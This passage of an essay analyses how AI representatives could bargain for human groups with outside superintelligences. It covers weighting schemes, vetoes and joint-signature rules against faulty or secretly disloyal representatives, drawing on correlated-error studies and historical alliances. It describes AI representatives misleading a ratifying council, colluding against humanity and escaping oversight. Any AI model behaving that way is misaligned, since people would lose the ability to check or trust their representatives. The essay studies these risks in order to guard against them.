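Rival human groups would probably disagree about what an outsider intends or whether a treaty will last. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies two parties with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both. He looks for efficient policies, meaning no other policy would be better for both parties when each judges by its own beliefs.

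Under an efficient policy, the machine uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and over time it gives more weight to whichever party better predicts what the machine observes. Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.5 each. A thinks there is a 0.9 chance that an outsider will keep a promise, and B thinks the chance is 0.1. If the outsider keeps it, the machine multiplies A's weight by 0.9 and B's by 0.1, giving 0.45 and 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If A predicts better by the same margin again, the ratio becomes 81 to 1.

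Both parties want this arrangement beforehand because each expects to be right, like Dai's two systems betting on whether an asteroid contains ice. Both can prefer such a bet to equal shares even when they value half of something at more than half as much as the whole. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. They make opposite forecasts about the colour their robot will see, each with 90 per cent confidence. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split.

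The group that loses the bet may want to leave afterwards. Suppose groups A and B share 100 units, and doubling a group's share always adds the same amount to its utility. The efficient policy then divides the units in proportion to the weights, so B's share falls from 50 to 10 after one bad forecast. If B could get 20 units by leaving, only an enforceable commitment would keep it from leaving. The groups could instead agree that the loser always keeps 20. Before the event, each would expect 74 units from this limited bet, compared with 82 from the full bet and 50 from equal shares, so both would still prefer it to equal shares.

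Critch acknowledges that his result leaves out what each party could get without a deal, so a policy that served one party and ignored the other would count as efficient. He also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but real parties might lie about their beliefs to gain influence. He says that parties who cannot agree on a policy may prefer separate systems, which could mean an arms race if the parties are nations. A mandate that could reduce a group's influence to almost nothing might therefore be efficient in theory and still keep the parties from creating a single representative.

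Many people would also object in principle. Democracies do not take votes away from citizens who make bad forecasts, and if they did, the people with the least information would tend to lose their votes. A representative could reduce the problem by sharing its evidence before anyone signed, because groups with identical beliefs keep their original weights. But a group that did not trust the representative would have little reason to adopt its forecasts.

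### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The Pareto principle is also less convincing when people's beliefs differ. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objects that the principle treats a shared preference as binding even when people hold it for conflicting reasons. He calls this spurious unanimity and argues that society should not have to follow it.

Suppose an outsider offers to pay for a hundred-year lease of Mars. Group A wants to settle Mars when the lease ends, while group B wants people never to settle there. Including the payment, the lease has these values for them:

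| What the outsider does | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves on time | +10 | −20 |
| Never leaves | −20 | +10 |

A is 90 per cent sure that the outsider will leave, and B is 90 per cent sure that it will stay. A gains 10 units if it leaves and loses 20 if it stays, while B's payoffs are the reverse. Each expects a gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so both tell the representative to accept, even though one of them will lose 20 units and the other will gain only 10. A should accept only if the chance of departure is above two thirds, and B only if it is below one third, so if they shared a forecast, at least one should refuse. An outsider could deliberately produce this kind of unanimity by hinting to each group that it will do what that group hopes.

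A policy efficient in Critch's sense could include this lease, because both groups prefer it by their own beliefs. Critch asks what parties would agree to, whereas Mongin asks what their agreement justifies. A representative whose principals can leave has to consider what they would agree to. If they cannot leave, it has more reason to protect them from their mistakes. As a modest safeguard, the representative could check whether any single forecast would lead every group to accept an offer, and warn them if none would.

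### What people would want if they knew more

A mandate could also start from the wishes people would have after learning and reflecting. Yudkowsky proposed this for a superintelligence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but not get him the diamond he wants.

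The system would first model each person to work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would also consider how they might develop by living and talking with others. It would then look for wishes that many of these people would share and few would strongly oppose. Strength would count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The system would act on the wishes it found, but it would need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent one. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would stop safely or ask its programmers.

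This procedure would base the decision about the Mars lease on what A and B would want if they knew whether the outsider would leave. With that knowledge, they would no longer agree. But Yudkowsky's caution about acting works less well in bargaining, where not answering an offer leaves people at the disagreement point. An outsider that could make that point worse could exploit a representative that was slow to accept.

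People would also find the result hard to check. Yudkowsky says that humans guessing a friend's deeper wishes should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, though he thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions. If the representative refused an offer that most people wanted, those people would have to trust that wiser versions of themselves would refuse it too. The proposal gives no formula for balancing strong wishes against widely shared ones, so somebody would have to choose the weights.

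### A parliament inside the representative

In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched a bargaining procedure for a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. Newberry and Ord developed it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Each theory gets seats in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's confidence in it. To write humanity's mandate, a representative could instead give seats to human groups in proportion to their populations, and the groups would bargain without having to resolve their disagreements first.

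The members would then negotiate by trading votes and proposing compromises. When they voted, they would believe that an option with 10 per cent of the votes had a 10 per cent chance of winning. A majority could not ignore a small group, because every vote against the majority's plan would seem to lower the plan's chance of winning. In reality, the option with the most votes would always win, which avoids a lottery choosing something nearly everyone hates.

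Newberry and Ord can assume that imaginary members don't know about this trick, but they admit that the members of a real parliament would work it out. Similarly, if human groups knew how their representative worked, a group with 51 per cent of the seats could ask why its simulated members had made unnecessary concessions. The groups could hold a real lottery instead, but they would have to accept any result.

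Unlike a weighted sum, a fixed number of seats prevents a group from gaining influence by claiming that every issue is vital, since the group has to give up votes on some issues to win on others. However, the parliament can produce the same circular results as majority voting. Newberry and Ord say this problem shrinks as the parliament decides more issues together, though deciding everything at once would be impossibly complex. A treaty already combines many issues, so the method might suit bargaining well, unless the outsider insisted on settling each issue separately.

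### Bargaining from an equal start

In a 2010 LessWrong discussion, one participant proposed replacing imaginary members with actual AI systems, one for each person and with that person's utility function. On a fixed date, a random draw would give one system control of everything. Until then, the systems would negotiate under a supervisor that helped enforce their agreements. The lottery would be the disagreement point, giving everyone an equal chance of getting their own way if the systems reached no agreement. If they all agreed on a plan, it would no longer matter which system won the draw.

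Threats could distort this equal start. Suppose two people, A and B, each get 10 units if their own system wins and 2 if the other's does, so each expects 6 from the lottery. A's system then commits to leaving B with −10 if it wins. B now expects (10 − 10)/2 = 0, while A still expects 6, so B will accept much worse terms to avoid the lottery. The person with more to lose is easier to threaten, even though both have the same chance of winning.

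The participant suggested making every system value any outcome worse than the lottery as equal to the lottery. Threats would then have no effect, but the systems would also ignore warnings of real disasters. In this example, B's system would accept a plan with equal chances of 12 and −100, because it would count the −100 as 6 and calculate an expected value of 9.

Others in the discussion doubted that people would take part honestly, or at all. Someone who wanted 6 units of a good could build a system with a goal of 12, then have it accept 6 in return for a favour. Powerful people might also refuse to start as equals. The participant replied that the method could use unequal starting shares, but people would then have to agree on those shares, which is much the same problem as agreeing on weights.

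### Trading Earth for distant resources

Combining groups' wishes in one mandate can benefit all of them when they value goods differently. Suppose groups A and B share 10 units of land on Earth and 10 units of energy from a distant star. A values each unit of land at 3 and each unit of energy at 1, while B values land at 1 and energy at 3. Splitting both goods equally gives each group 5 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 20. A representative with a joint mandate would give A all the land and B all the energy, which is worth 30 to each.

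Separate representatives could make the same trade, but an outsider might reach them first. It could offer A 2 units of land for A's 5 units of energy, and B 2 units of energy for B's 5 units of land. Each group would accept, because its total would rise from 20 to 21. The outsider would keep 3 units of each good merely for acting as a middleman.

The joint mandate also lets the representative trade away something one group cannot do without. Suppose A lives on the land, and an outsider offers 11 units of energy for all of it. With equal weights, the representative would accept, because A would lose 30 and B would gain 33. Even giving A all 21 units of energy afterwards would not compensate it, because they would be worth only 21 to A. Unequal weights could leave A worse off even without an outsider. If a bad forecast had left A with one ninth of B's weight, the representative would give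 B the land, because 9 × 1 is more than 1 × 3.

The sum would protect A better if A's last few units of land counted for far more than the rest, as they should if A could not survive without them. B might then suspect A of exaggerating their value.

A parliament would give A some protection, but perhaps not enough. Suppose A has 10 per cent of the seats and, without a compromise, the members expect a lottery between two plans. B's plan is to sell the land and give B all the energy, which is worth 63 to B. A's plan is to keep everything for A, which is worth 40 to A. B therefore expects 0.9 × 63 = 56.7 from the lottery, and A expects 0.1 × 40 = 4. If the outsider will buy part of the land at the same rate, both groups would do better under a compromise in which A keeps about 1.3 to 1.9 units of land and B gets all the energy, but A would still lose most of its home. Bargaining among personal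 AI systems would give the same range if A had 10 per cent of the population, because the systems would face the same lottery.

Extrapolated volition might save all the land, either because A's objection was strong enough to prevent a sale or because B's people would not want to take it after further reflection. Nobody could be sure of that in advance. The principals could instead forbid the representative from selling land that A needs to survive. B would then have 30 units instead of 63, and A would keep its 30. But other groups would have reason to demand exceptions for whatever they valued most, and with enough exceptions, the representative would have nothing left to offer.

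## Joint signatures, vetoes and protection against a faulty representative

A mandate protects people only if the representative obeys it. Even if human groups agreed on every exception they wanted, they could still lose everything to a representative with a hidden flaw or a secret loyalty. One safeguard is to build several representatives and let none of them bind humanity alone. How well this works depends on how many must sign an agreement, which can matter more than how many representatives there are.

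### How many must sign

Suppose each representative has a 10 per cent chance of being secretly faulty, independently of the others. A faulty one signs bad agreements and refuses good ones, and a sound one does the opposite. With a single representative, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of making either mistake. With five, the chances depend on the rule:

| Signatures needed | Chance of accepting a bad agreement (per cent) | Chance of missing a good one (per cent) |
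|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41 | 0.001 |
| Three | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Four | 0.05 | 8 |
| All five | 0.001 | 41 |

Suppose humanity has five representatives, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being faulty. If any one of them can bind humanity, a bad agreement passes when at least one is faulty. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, about four times the risk with a single representative. If all five must sign, a bad agreement passes only when all five are faulty, which has a chance of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But any faulty representative can then veto a good agreement, so humanity misses 41 per cent of those.

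The best rule depends on how harmful it is to accept a bad agreement compared with missing a good one. If good and bad offers are equally common, requiring a fourth signature is worthwhile when a bad agreement does more than 9 times as much harm as missing a good one. Requiring a fifth is worthwhile only when it does more than 729 times as much. An agreement that risked extinction might meet that test, but a ten-year lease of desert land would not.

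One government, or all governments together, could give five AI systems the same mandate and require three to agree, so the five signatures don't have to come from five human groups.

### Faults that coincide

The calculation is too optimistic if representatives tend to be faulty together. Suppose a flaw in a shared training method has a 5 per cent chance of making all five faulty. Otherwise, each has an independent chance of about 5.3 per cent of being faulty, so the total risk for each is still 10 per cent.

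| Signatures needed | Chance of accepting a bad agreement (per cent) | Chance of missing a good one (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 28 | 5.0 |
| Three | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Four | 5.0 | 7 |
| All five | 5.0 | 28 |

No rule can now reduce the risk of a bad agreement below 5 per cent. Requiring all five signatures instead of three lowers that risk by only about 0.1 percentage points but causes humanity to miss more than five times as many good agreements.

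Software engineers have studied this problem in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program and a vote among the versions decides each output. In a 1986 experiment reported by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their faults were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). In a million tests of 48 programs, two or more failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected from independent faults.

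Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and 68 per cent of the possible groups never failed. Ron and his co-authors traced most errors to weaknesses in the specification. Representatives could likewise all misread an ambiguous clause in their mandate, even if different developers had built them.

The gain was smaller in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five, the share was below 30 per cent.

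Using different developers may not be enough to prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Among 15 small models making rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors than models from different families.

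These studies measured ordinary mistakes on tasks with known answers. Representatives might share disloyalty less often than they share such mistakes, for instance if one company's employee had planted it, or more often if it came from a training method that every developer used. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques and seven ways they can fail, and points out that combining techniques adds no protection if they all fail under the same conditions.

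Shared faults also make disagreement harder to interpret. Suppose each representative has a 10% chance of being faulty, and four sign while one refuses. If faults are independent and good and bad offers are equally common, the odds are 729 to 1 that the agreement is good and the one refusing is faulty. But if the four are copies of one model, so that all are sound or all are faulty, and a different developer built the fifth, the odds are even, because four sound copies and a faulty fifth are as likely as the reverse (0.9 × 0.1 in each case). A bloc should therefore give a group of copies one vote, and investigate when a system built differently refuses.

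### Whether many superintelligences are safer than one

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, that humans would probably be safer with many superintelligences than with one. In their thought experiment, each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one defeats all the others, the winner has a 90 per cent chance of being misaligned. If a large population survives, about 10 per cent of it will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates. Humans might also have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do today.

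How much these advocates could achieve depends on whose consent an agreement needs. If each of 20 superintelligences has an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 88 per cent, but the chance that most are is less than one in a million. A lone advocate could protect humans if every agreement needed its signature, but it could do little if a majority could bind everyone or if the other 19 could make agreements without it.

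Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's models leave this possibility out because they assume that the systems do not bargain to avoid conflict. They defend the assumption with the political scientist James Fearon's work on why rational parties go to war. Bargaining can fail because each side gains by misrepresenting its private information, or because neither trusts the other to keep a deal. For example, a stronger system could accept concessions from a weaker one and still benefit from attacking it. This defence is less convincing for systems that can read each other's code. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that more than one system would probably survive if the systems did bargain. However, the surviving systems could also make deals at humanity's expense.

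They also acknowledge the danger that humans could become "civilian casualties" of a long war among AI systems. They accept that if such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble on a single system being aligned.

A critic of the draft doubted that a world with one friendly system in ten was likely. If developers know how to align a superintelligence, most of their systems may be aligned, and if they don't, perhaps none will be. In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that every system is aligned and a 90 per cent chance that none is, so having many systems gives no more protection than having one.

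Making the systems more varied would reduce this danger, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that it could also make it harder to align them all with the same method. Suppose one well-tested method leaves a 5 per cent chance that all five of humanity's representatives are faulty together, while five less-tested methods might leave each representative with an independent 15 per cent chance of being faulty. If three of the five must sign, using the five methods reduces the risk of accepting a bad agreement from 5 to 2.7 per cent. If each representative had a 20 per cent chance of being faulty, the risk would be 5.8 per cent and the single method would be better.

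Another argument for having many systems is that developers could learn from the first one's faults before building the next, whereas a lone superintelligence that controls everything has to be right the first time. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, adds that the other systems would have strong reasons to band together against a dangerous one. He thinks the systems' values need only overlap, as people's do, for the result to be reasonably good for humans.

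This argument works only if the first mistake can still be corrected. If a faulty representative can sign a permanent agreement alone, replacing it with an improved one will come too late. Joint signatures make that harder, and expiry dates let people reconsider an agreement after they have learned more.

Millidge himself has doubts, because cooperation of this kind needs systems with roughly equal power, and he thinks they might merge until only one is left. A commenter on the talk saw no good reason to expect coalitions of AI systems to include humans. Systems that care about people might also fall behind their competitors. Suppose an outsider's resources double each year, while a representative's grow by 90 per cent because it spends some on its principals. If they start with equal resources, the outsider will have 1.7 times as much after ten years and 13 times as much after fifty.

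### Promises not to settle separately

A joint signature protects nobody if members of the bloc can leave and sign on their own. Wartime allies have the same problem, because an enemy can offer one of them a separate peace and then concentrate its forces on the rest.

On 5 September 1914, Britain, France and Russia promised not to make peace separately during the First World War or demand peace terms without each other's prior agreement. On 1 January 1942, 26 governments signed the Declaration by United Nations, promising not to make a separate armistice or peace with the enemy. The later pledge added armistices but did not require the governments to agree terms in advance. Its commitment to fight covered only the countries each government was already at war with, so the Soviet Union could remain neutral towards Japan until 1945.

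Russia broke the first pledge. The Bolsheviks, who took power in November 1917, did not consider themselves bound by the tsar's promises. They called for a general peace and, when the Allies did not join the talks, negotiated alone. In March 1918 they signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, in which Russia gave up Ukraine, Poland, Finland and much of the Baltic region. Germany had already begun moving troops west, and within three weeks of the treaty it launched a major offensive in France. The Allies later sent soldiers to Russia but could not bring it back into the war.

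The 1942 pledge held among the main allies fighting Germany. They expected to win, and from 1943 the United States and Britain publicly demanded unconditional surrender, which left Germany with little to offer either of them separately. Even so, in 1945 Stalin accused his allies of bad faith over secret contacts in Switzerland about the surrender of German forces in Italy. Human groups could likewise publish the terms that all their representatives insist on, and could reduce suspicion by giving every member a record of every contact with an outsider.

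Something would still have to enforce the pledge. A bad reputation won't deter a group whose separate deal makes it safe forever, and no court has authority over everybody in the way that one had authority over the European governments that signed open skies agreements. The members could each put down a deposit instead. In the earlier game, where any two of three players can take 100 units, A gets 50 from the human bloc, and the outsider can offer it almost 100 to leave. If A would forfeit 50 units of its other property to B by leaving, no offer would be worth accepting. However, A might not own that much, and the deposit would have to be kept where neither A nor the outsider could seize it.

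The members could also make separate deals impossible to carry out. For example, their data centres could require digital keys from all five members before running an outsider's programs. If only some members signed a deal, they couldn't deliver the computing they had promised unless the outsider could bypass this requirement.

Representatives could inspect each other's code to confirm that none would sign alone. But Russia broke its pledge after a revolution replaced the government that had made it. A principal could similarly replace an honest representative with one willing to leave the bloc. A pledge not to sign alone therefore has to restrict what the principal can deliver as well as what its representative can sign. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that commitment problems are especially likely between AI systems and humans, so an outsider might also doubt that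 a human bloc would stay together long enough to keep its side of a deal.

Even if the pledge were perfectly enforced, the members could disagree about which agreement to accept. The Alignment Forum post *responses to apparent rationalist confusions* distinguishes this problem from the problem of acting together. A deadlock would give each member more reason to look for a way out of the pledge.

### How a need for approval can strengthen a negotiator

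A negotiator bound by a rule that makes agreement harder can also get better terms. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator may gain from being visibly unable to concede. The political scientist Robert Putnam developed the idea in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), which describes international talks as games on two levels. Governments bargain with each other, and each must then persuade its legislature or public to ratify the result. A side's "win-set" is the set of agreements that would win approval at home. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap, but the side with the smaller one may get a better deal.

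In the earlier energy example, an equal split of the surplus gives humanity 35 of the 100 units. If a human council must ratify the agreement and will reject anything below 40, the outsider has reason to offer 40, because it would keep 60 units and would get only 50 without a deal. Humanity gains 5 units because its representative lacks the authority to accept less.

The outsider can do the same. If it needs approval from a partner that will reject anything below 65, humanity can get at most 35, and the win-sets no longer overlap. Both sides keep what they had, and the 30 units of surplus are lost. Humanity's limit is also risky if the outsider might not believe it. Suppose the limit either raises humanity's share from 35 to 40 or causes the talks to fail, leaving humanity with 20. It is worth having only if the chance of failure is below one quarter.

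Later work narrowed Schelling's claim. Keisuke Iida showed in 1993 that uncertainty about what a legislature will accept can lead negotiators to sign agreements that it then rejects. In a 2001 model, Ahmer Tarar found that needing approval at home does not always help a negotiator when the other side needs it too. Peter Evans concluded from the historical case studies in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), which Putnam helped to edit, that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose and rarely gained much when they did.

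A superintelligence could probably predict how a council would vote, which might make real limits more useful in bargaining and bluffs less so. It might also try to change the council's mind. The members would have to rely on AI systems to explain the agreement, and a representative that wanted it approved could mislead them. Ratification also takes time. If a council needs a month to vote, outsiders could settle the matter among themselves first.

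### Wallonia and the trade agreement with Canada

The trade agreement between the European Union and Canada nearly failed in 2016 because of a small region's veto. After seven years of talks, the two sides planned to sign at a summit on 27 October. Every member state had to agree, and Belgium's federal government could not sign without the consent of its regions. On 14 October, the parliament of Wallonia voted against the agreement. Wallonia had about 3.6 million people, less than 1 per cent of the EU's population.

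The Walloon government objected to special courts in which foreign investors could sue states, and worried that its farmers would face competition. Canada's trade minister walked out of talks with Wallonia on 21 October. Belgian politicians reached a compromise on 27 October, too late for the summit, and the EU and Canada signed three days later.

Wallonia won promises to protect its farmers and got Belgium to ask the European Court of Justice to review the investor courts. The EU and Canada also issued a joint statement on how to interpret the agreement but did not change its main text. In 2019 the Court of Justice found the investor courts compatible with EU law. The veto had given Wallonia more influence over its own partners than over Canada. It also gave Canada reason to doubt that the EU could keep its word, which would be a serious weakness for a human bloc bargaining with outsiders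 under time pressure.

The agreement then needed approval from about 38 national and regional parliaments. If each had an independent 99 per cent chance of approving it, the chance that all would approve would be 68 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it would be 14 per cent. Cyprus's parliament voted against the agreement in 2020, but most of it had been provisionally in force since 2017, because the EU can apply the parts under its own authority without waiting for every parliament. In later agreements with Singapore and Vietnam, the EU put investment protection in a separate treaty, so that a national veto over investment could not stop the trade deal.

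### Four ways to organise the signatures

Human groups could instruct one signatory together, form a bloc in which all must sign, form one in which a majority is enough, or let each representative sign alone within limits that none may concede. These designs compare as follows:

| Design | Resistance to separate offers | Legitimacy | Speed | Effect of faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signatory instructed by many | High, if groups cannot deal alone | Every group has a say, but those that lose the argument are bound | Fast once it has instructions | One fault can harm everybody |
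| Bloc with unanimity | High for deals the bloc must sign | Every group consents | Slowest | One faulty member can block a good deal |
| Bloc with majority rule | Medium, since a majority can sell out the rest | Outvoted groups are bound | Medium | Few mistakes, unless faults coincide |
| Free representatives with shared limits | Low, except where a limit applies | Each group decides for itself | Fastest | A fault mostly harms one group, if the limits hold |

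A single signatory has the 10 per cent risk from the first calculation, and a small group that captured it could sign for everybody. The groups it represents could keep the single mandate and reduce both risks by having several independently built systems check each agreement before the signatory could complete it.

Unanimity makes it harder for an outsider to buy approval of a harmful agreement, because the outsider must satisfy every member. But a rival can block a good agreement by winning over just one. A member can also hold out for a larger share. If the bloc stands to gain 30 units and four members have agreed to take 4 each, the fifth can demand almost all of the remaining 14.

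Majority rule brings back the problem of the orbital mirrors, where two signatures out of three were enough to harm everyone. The bloc could guard against this by requiring outsiders to pay every member the same amount, however each voted. Suppose an agreement would leave each of five members 10 units worse off before any payment. Instead of winning three votes for a little over 30 units, an outsider would have to pay all five members more than 10 each, or over 50 in total. No member could earn more by voting for the agreement, so each would have reason to vote on the agreement's merits.

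The fourth design gives human groups the most freedom. Its limits might forbid any representative from agreeing to dim the Sun, take another group's property or help an outsider attack people. A representative whose code rules out these concessions would also have the advantage that Schelling described. But a faulty representative might ignore the limits, and with five groups and independent faults, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one representative is faulty. Other representatives would therefore have to check each agreement, and could block it only if it crossed a limit. If three of five independent checkers had to approve, the chance of passing a forbidden agreement would fall back to 0.9 per cent. Outsiders could still play the groups off against each other within the limits.

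Human groups could use different rules for different subjects, as the EU did when it separated investment from trade. They might require every group to sign anything permanent that affects everybody, let a majority approve agreements that expire, and leave each group free to lease its own deserts. They would have to decide which rule covered each new offer, and an outsider would have reason to present a permanent concession as a temporary one.
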